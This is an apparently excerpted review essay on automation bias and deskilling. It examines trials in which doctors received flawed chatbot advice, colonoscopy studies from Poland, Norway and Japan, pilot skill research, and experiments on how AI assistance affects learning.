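A chatbot can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's normal advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

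The group with normal advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for the group whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Some doctors did not consult it, and half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered a doctor's performance more than these averages suggest.

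Doctors in the trial did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even though they were trained and free to ignore it. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without fully protecting them.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained to use AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's score on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. They may have become better at judging when to trust the advice, but the traffic light also gave them new evidence about each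 case, so a doctor who simply obeyed it would improve too.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of this kind use written cases. The study tested spoken consultations in which an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information, and it also found signs of over-reliance.

### The annotation experiment

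The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with a much larger experiment, on people with no special expertise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

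To reject a figure, some workers only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one. The second group accepted more wrong figures, which fits the idea that people avoid effort, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the figure was wrong.

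Workers with a more favourable attitude to AI also accepted more errors. Their experience of this particular AI mattered less. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the others, yet the two groups treated the later figures alike. This does not fit well with the idea that trust grows when an AI is right and falls when it is wrong, though three figures may be too few to change trust.

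Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI, so their experiment can show what raises or lowers reliance but not how much of it was excessive. Many of the errors that people accepted may have been too hard for them to spot. They caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. Someone who doesn't know the rules would probably make the same mistakes without AI.

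### When is it wrong not to check?

Checking takes time, and an aid that is nearly always right may not be worth checking for long. Suppose an aid is wrong in one case in 1,000, an uncorrected error costs £10,000, and a check catches half of the errors. Each check then saves £5 on average. If the employee's time costs £60 an hour, a two-minute check costs £2 and is worth making, but a ten-minute check costs £10 and is not. An employee who skips the ten-minute check is making the right choice, even though some errors will get through as a result.

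Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. They said researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would look, then show that the real operator looked less often. In Skitka's experiment, for example, an ignored gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so someone who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of these events. If other tasks made that the best schedule, the misses would be nobody's fault. Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes that passage.

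*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a model to supply the missing standard. The model calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulator where one of the tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people monitored less efficiently when the automation's reliability was constant and high. But the model also implies that the best schedule is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the £10,000 example a more reliable aid should be checked less often. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which penalties the researcher includes.

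Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the problem by using aids that fail unusually often. The sham AI for mammography was wrong on 12 of 40 test cases, and the chatbot advice on 3 of 6. A radiologist used to better software might reasonably check less than those error rates would justify. This is less of an excuse for Skitka's students, who knew that the aid could fail and even overestimated how often it did. They still ignored the correct reading in front of them, and gained nothing measurable by doing so.

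According to Jovchevski and colleagues, some philosophers call any assumption that narrows down the possibilities a bias, even if it is useful, while others reserve the word for a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. They count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available and the error was not caused by an unreasonable workload. By that definition, Skitka's students showed automation bias, but an operator with 20 seconds to approve each decision may not have.

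People also rely too little on good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy at West Point and of the general public answered an identification task, received AI advice and could then change their answer. They followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice significantly more often than that. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also gave good advice too little weight. Telling people to rely less on AI might therefore lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. People seem to lack the ability to tell when the aid is wrong.

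Over-reliance may not be specific to automated advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice worsened doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. However, an automated system can comment on every scan, which a colleague doesn't usually do.

### One name for several causes

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance", arguing that several mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks over-reliant and that training aimed at one may leave the others in place. For instance, a radiologist who misses a cancer the software didn't mark may have stopped searching carefully, or she may have seen the shadow and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless.

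Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the aid anyway. They associate the first with negligence and the second with excessive trust. A screen that makes the evidence easier to see might help with weak automation bias, but it would do little for someone who has already seen the evidence and still chose the aid.

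Skitka's second experiment supports Alberdi and colleagues, since the briefing reduced only commission errors. "Over-reliance" is still a useful name for the result, because researchers can count the extra errors people make with an aid before they know what causes them, but it is less useful as an explanation. If several mechanisms produce over-reliance, a common cause of over-reliance and deskilling would have to act through all of them, or it would explain only some of the errors.

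### Experts doing their own jobs

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task resembling their real work, and these included all four studies without automation bias. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

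Incentives may not be the main reason. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so a larger reward might have worked. Expertise is another plausible reason, given the results for experienced readers of brain scans. But a count of 13 studies is a crude measure, especially as studies of experts tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. And the radiologists, breast-screening readers and pilots in the experiments above were experts doing tasks close to their usual work, yet many still followed bad advice or missed what the aid had missed.

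But none of those experts had a real patient or passenger at risk. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial in real screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds, which could include those that readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). The trial did not examine how readers behaved on the cancers that the AI missed, so some readers may well have over-relied on it, but any resulting harm was not large enough to cancel out the AI's benefit.

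## Evidence that experienced people lose skill

Most experiments on over-reliance end too soon for anyone's skill to change. Very few researchers have tested experienced people's unaided skill before and after a long period of using an aid, and much of the argument that aids erode skill rests on older research on what happens when people stop practising.

### How skills fade without practice

In a 1998 meta-analysis of skill retention, Arthur and colleagues looked at people who had learned a task and then gone without doing it, with no decision aid involved. According to Gan and Gan's summary, unused skills decay, and they decay faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. Reading a scan is cognitive and demands accuracy, so that skill should fade faster than, say, steering. Gan and Gan also cite Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), who found that retention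 in safety-critical professions depends on initial training, later practice and task complexity.

People who use a decision-support system rarely stop doing the task entirely. A radiologist with AI still looks at every image. Gan and Gan's model can represent this because it calculates future skill as what remains of present skill plus what practice and training add. Suppose a radiologist loses 10% of her skill each month, and her normal work restores the same amount. If an aid halves the practice she gets from her work, her skill falls to 95% of its original level after one month, 77% after six months and 64% after a year. It levels off at 50%, because by then the monthly loss has shrunk to match the reduced gain.

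The 10% and the half are invented, and nobody has good figures for either. Reading scans with an aid might be nearly as good practice as reading them alone, or nearly worthless. Arthur and colleagues' result makes deskilling plausible, but a hospital can't use it to predict how much skill its radiologists will lose.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, and researchers can use simulators to test how well they fly without it. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots this way and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots manually fly a precision approach, in which the pilot follows instrument guidance down to the runway. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school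 did.

This is what we would expect if flying skill fades. A pilot with 15,000 hours who has hardly flown by hand this year may fly a worse approach than one with far fewer hours but more recent practice. But the study compared different pilots, and those who practise more may differ in other ways. For example, pilots on long-haul routes make fewer landings, and they may be older and fly larger aircraft. Some pilots may also fly by hand more often because they are good at it.

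In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakened skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The pattern matches Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones, and it suggests that a test of hand-flying alone would miss most of the loss. However, the pilots in the simulator study were already used to automation when they were tested, so the study can't show how good their thinking had been before.

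Margondai and colleagues add that automation increased mind-wandering. A pilot who was daydreaming when an alarm sounded may diagnose the fault badly without having forgotten how to diagnose faults. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris similarly distinguished a pilot's awareness of the current situation from practised skill.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors during real flights. But in 2016 a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it is hard to say whether lack of practice caused the errors.

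### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

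In November and December 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. They were taking part in a trial that used the AI only on some days, so the same endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give staff time to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

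The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with the AI off | Change (percentage points) |
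|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

(The figures for after the introduction follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

Budzyń and colleagues note that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 may partly be regression to the mean. A centre that had an unusually lucky three months will probably do worse in the next three, whatever happens in between. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others. It is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because nobody chose these centres for their high rates.

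The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on days when the AI was on, compared with 22.4% when it was off and 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues question the trials that found AI useful, because if exposure to AI lowers unaided performance, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this is difficult to support without knowing whether the doctors who did the unaided colonoscopies in each trial had used AI before.

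### Objections to the Polish study

The patients before and after were different people. The later group included more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the difference between the groups, and says it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an unaided colonoscopy. But the rate fell among women in both age groups and among men under 60, so a shift in age and sex is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

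A second complaint is about workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. This weakens the objection, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies and so left out the screening work that the centres had been doing before the suspension. Their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. The suspension is still a worry, since patients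 from a waiting list may differ from those the centres had been seeing.

The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Zhou points out that withdrawal time could greatly affect detection. If the endoscopists had begun withdrawing faster on days without AI, they would have missed more adenomas even with no loss of skill at recognising them.

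Margondai and colleagues consider the secondary outcomes hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas declined significantly. The first result is weak evidence against a loss. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same relative fall as in the detection rate (21%). The fall was not statistically significant because the count varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas was flat, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. However, these are rare, and the margin of error was about half the original figure in either direction. They also tend to be larger, so even a less careful endoscopist might see them.

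With only 19 endoscopists, a few can strongly affect the result. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall drop. There is no obvious reason why AI should deskill women more than men, and the pattern may come from a few endoscopists who did unusually well in the autumn. Individual rates can't settle this, because the endoscopists averaged only about 42 colonoscopies each before AI was introduced, and someone with a true rate of 28% could easily record anything from 14% to 42% over so few.

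Three letters to the journal followed. In a reply published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field now had to determine whether the effect was genuine. They did not discuss workload or withdrawal times again, which the original paper had listed as limitations. They cited Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, but a correlation between those skills and recent practice cannot establish that.

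Brumfiel (2025) reported for NPR that Romańczyk nevertheless believes the drop is real and thinks that the AI improves his own colonoscopies. News coverage has been less careful. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, although it also quotes Mori saying that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

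A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal design. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory must identify by examining the tissue.

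Six of the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial. Their detection rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. Three did worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better. The other seven were less experienced and did not get significantly better or worse either, though ordinary improvement could hide any loss in people who are still learning.

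The Norwegian result doesn't clearly contradict the Polish one. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after using the AI were 0.93 times their odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the fall in Poland. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so the intervals overlap. The Norwegian trial rules out a very large lasting loss among these six endoscopists, but not a moderate one.

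The AI also gave the experienced endoscopists no measurable benefit while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it effectively, and several found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to an aid keep practising as before, so they have little reason to lose skill. The study would have been a stronger test of skill loss if the endoscopists had come to depend on the aid.

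Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. In Poland, the endoscopists did their unaided colonoscopies while still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway they did them after they had stopped using it. Perhaps the effect lasts only while people keep using AI. A brief dip would also be hard to see in Norway, because the experienced endoscopists did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and the analysis pooled them. If someone did badly for the first 20 and then recovered, the average would barely change.

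Japanese data don't fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI, by 53 endoscopists. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived kept improving when they worked without it, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest.

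| | Poland | Norway, experienced group | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 53 |
| When they worked without AI | On days with the AI off, during a period of regular use | After the researchers had removed the AI | In rooms without AI, during a period of regular use |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
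| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | Did not decline over three years |

The Japanese study also has problems. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients with and without AI may also have differed, despite the researchers' efforts to match them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that the endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reports 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, since AI should make little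 difference to finding tumours that averaged 2 cm across. If so, similar differences could have affected the detection rates. The group adds that endoscopists may have learned something from the AI and applied it in the rooms without it.

Of three studies of the same procedure, one found a decline and two found no clear change. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. There is even less evidence in other specialties. Sánchez found no direct evidence beyond the Polish study. However, when accountants at one firm lost software they had used for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

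### Lost ability or withheld effort

Even if the fall in Poland was real and AI caused it, the endoscopists might still have been as capable as before. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suspects that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

The accounting in Gan and Gan's model can be used to estimate how fast skill would have to fade for lack of practice to explain the fall in detection. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If the aided ones were worthless as practice and the detection rate is proportional to skill, a 21% fall in three months would require skill to fade by about 15% a month in someone who did no colonoscopies at all. An endoscopist who took a year off would return with 13% of their former skill. That is hard to believe of people with decades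 of experience, and the rate would have to be even higher if aided colonoscopies are of any use as practice. The calculation is crude, but it makes lack of practice an unlikely explanation for most of the fall.

Budzyń and colleagues propose an explanation closer to withheld effort than to lost skill. They suggest that people who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They also cite a mammography study as showing that people detect less when they merely expect AI support. If expectation alone can have this effect, detection could fall without any loss of skill.

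Using AI might also change how endoscopists search for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps. In another letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. Someone used to waiting may keep doing so for a while without the AI. However, Troya and colleagues observed the reduced eye movement while the AI was on, so it is a guess that the habit continues when it is off.

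Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that people redirect their attention. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities staff need when the AI is missing or misleading. This is a sensible account of long-term use, but the study did not measure whether anyone's technique improved in other respects.

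Lost confidence could also explain a fall in detection. An endoscopist used to a second opinion from the AI may leave a doubtful spot alone without one. Without a false-alarm rate, the detection rate can't distinguish this reluctance from lost ability. Researchers could partly separate the two by also counting the harmless growths that endoscopists removed. If that count fell along with adenoma detection, the endoscopists had probably become more reluctant to remove growths or were looking less carefully. If only adenoma detection fell, lost ability would be more likely.

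The reason adenoma detection fell matters a lot for the comparison between over-reliance and deskilling. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist who also commented for the Science Media Centre, said that the Polish study highlighted automation bias, although the AI was off during every colonoscopy in the main comparison. His description is understandable if the endoscopists were searching less carefully because they had got used to AI doing part of the job. The fall would then be a kind of complacency that carried over to procedures without AI, and the most cited evidence for deskilling would not be evidence of lost ability.

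### What retesting would show

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing people twice after a long period of aided work. The first test would come immediately after they lose the aid, under conditions that discourage low effort, such as a minimum withdrawal time and a reward for accuracy. The second would come after several weeks of ordinary work without the aid.

| Reason for the fall | First test, with full effort | After weeks of unaided work |
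|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Still below the original level | Improves with practice |
| Withheld effort | Back to the original level | Stays there if the effort continues |
| A habit of waiting for the aid | May be low for the first few cases | Back to the original level |
| Harder cases or worse working conditions | Still below the original level | Stays low until the cases or conditions change |

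Testing endoscopists on videos of the same difficulty before they first used AI and again afterwards would rule out a change in patients as an explanation for any change in their scores. Videos would not test how well they handle the camera, but they would test how well they recognise polyps, which is the task the AI takes over. The study would also need a group of similar endoscopists who had never used AI, to show how much scores drift without it.

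The results could still be hard to interpret, because people usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. An endoscopist who is back to normal after 20 colonoscopies might have dropped a bad habit or regained a lost ability, and the speed of recovery alone would not show which. The first few cases are therefore the most informative, and the Norwegian trial already has the records needed to examine them. The researchers could plot each experienced endoscopist's detection rate over successive colonoscopies after the AI was removed. With only six people the plot would be noisy, but a dip followed by a recovery would at least support the idea that the effect in Poland was temporary.

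## Evidence that skills fail to form

Unlike an experienced radiologist, a trainee who uses AI from the first day has no skill to lose. The AI does the work that would have built the trainee's skill.

Never-skilling is easier to study than the loss of skill in experts. Researchers can teach people something new, give a random half of them an aid, and test everyone without the aid the same day. The unaided half shows what the others would have learned without it. But most of these experiments are short, and someone who fails to learn something in one afternoon may well learn it the following week.

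### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short Python tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. They had 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. A random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

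The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The raw scores give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That is still a large difference (0.74 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group gained little from using the assistant. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

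The gap was widest on questions about debugging (working out why code fails). The unaided programmers had practised this more because they ran into more errors, a median of three against one in the AI group. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior". The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. The unaided group did better at every level of experience, so the result doesn't depend on inexperience, but the study provides little evidence about people who learn to program with AI from the start.

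Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
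| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The twelve people who asked the AI for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny. These scores therefore don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things. Retyping the AI's code by hand seems not to have helped, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

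### School mathematics with and without the answers

A trial in a Turkish high school avoided self-selection by assigning whole classes to different kinds of AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, final version 2025) followed nearly 1,000 students through four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on similar ones.

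Some classes practised with their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
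| With GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| With GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The figures for the two AI groups add the estimated effects to the average for students without AI.)

The GPT Base students scored 17% lower in relative terms, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, on the exam than students without AI. GPT Tutor removed almost all of that harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though their practice scores more than doubled. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful. Students with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam.

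GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it was also much more accurate than GPT Base. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it, which would be mis-skilling. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared exam problems according to how often the chatbot had failed on the matching practice problem. Their estimates imply that roughly two thirds of the loss would have remained if GPT Base had never made a mistake, although the margins of error are wide. The students' messages support this estimate, because GPT Base users most often just asked for the answer.

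### An explanation without a recommendation

Before chatbots were common, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from a decision aid while using it. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each fact about nutrition came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI, and the third tested what they had learned.

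Gajos and Mamykina tested a different form of AI help in each of three experiments. In the first, people saw a recommended answer and a one-line explanation before choosing. In the second, they chose, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer. Each experiment also included questions without AI, after which people learned whether they were right and, in some cases, also read an explanation.

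The table shows average learning, measured roughly as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the third.

| Form of AI help | With this help | No AI, told only whether they were right | No AI, told whether they were right and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
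| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms improved the decision at hand, but only the explanation alone produced clear learning, and a replication found the same. People can ignore an explanation when they also see the answer, but without the answer they have to think about the explanation to use it. Gajos and Mamykina cite a similar result from a navigation experiment by Dey and colleagues. People using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but they learned more about the route without the arrows.

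Surprisingly, the middle row of the table shows that people learned nothing extra from committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, even though earlier research had found that doing so reduces over-reliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may make people think harder about what they already know without making them take in what the AI tells them.

These experiments have weaknesses. Gajos and Mamykina tested explanations alone and recommendations in separate experiments, with different participants. Green arrows on the screen drew attention to the explanation in one case and to the answer in the others. The session took a median of six minutes, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. People who enjoy effortful thinking also learned more from the explanations than people who don't.

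### What later studies of chatbots found

The aid in those experiments gave one fixed sentence of explanation. Someone using a current chatbot can ask for the answer, an explanation or a hint, and can keep asking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers randomly gave people access to AI and observed how they used it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a study of 117 participants, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on learning.

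*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the price of AI help in a logic puzzle. It compared people's average reward rate in the first phase, before any AI help, with their rate in the last, after the help had ended. The rate rose by 1.95 for people who had no AI, 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.32 for those offered cheap help, who used it more. This order would be expected if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak because even the largest difference passed only a lenient statistical test.

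Other experiments found that AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. On tests taken without AI, the students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In an earlier draft, Contractor and Reyes attributed part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that access to an AI tutor raised university students' test scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone.

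### Calculators

Decades of classroom research mostly did not support teachers' similar worries about pocket calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, Hembree and Dessart (1986), which covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003), which covered 54. Both found that calculators improved students' skill at carrying out calculations and solving problems.

This is far more evidence than anyone has about chatbots, and it counts against the idea that handing part of a task to a machine always stops people from learning it. One possible reason is that a calculator does only part of the work. To find the price of 12 tickets at £7.50, a student with a calculator still has to know to multiply. A chatbot can take the question as written and return the finished answer. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest, as a hypothesis about why generative AI might be different, that earlier tools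 took over storage and calculation but left people to put the thought together themselves.

Bastani and colleagues add that chatbots cover far more skills than calculators and are much less reliable. The lower reliability matters less for learning than it might seem if most of the harm in their trial would have occurred even with a perfectly accurate chatbot. A study's results also depend on which skill it measures. A student who has always used a calculator may be good at word problems but poor at long division, and only a test without the calculator would show the weakness in long division.

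### Tutor trials that point different ways

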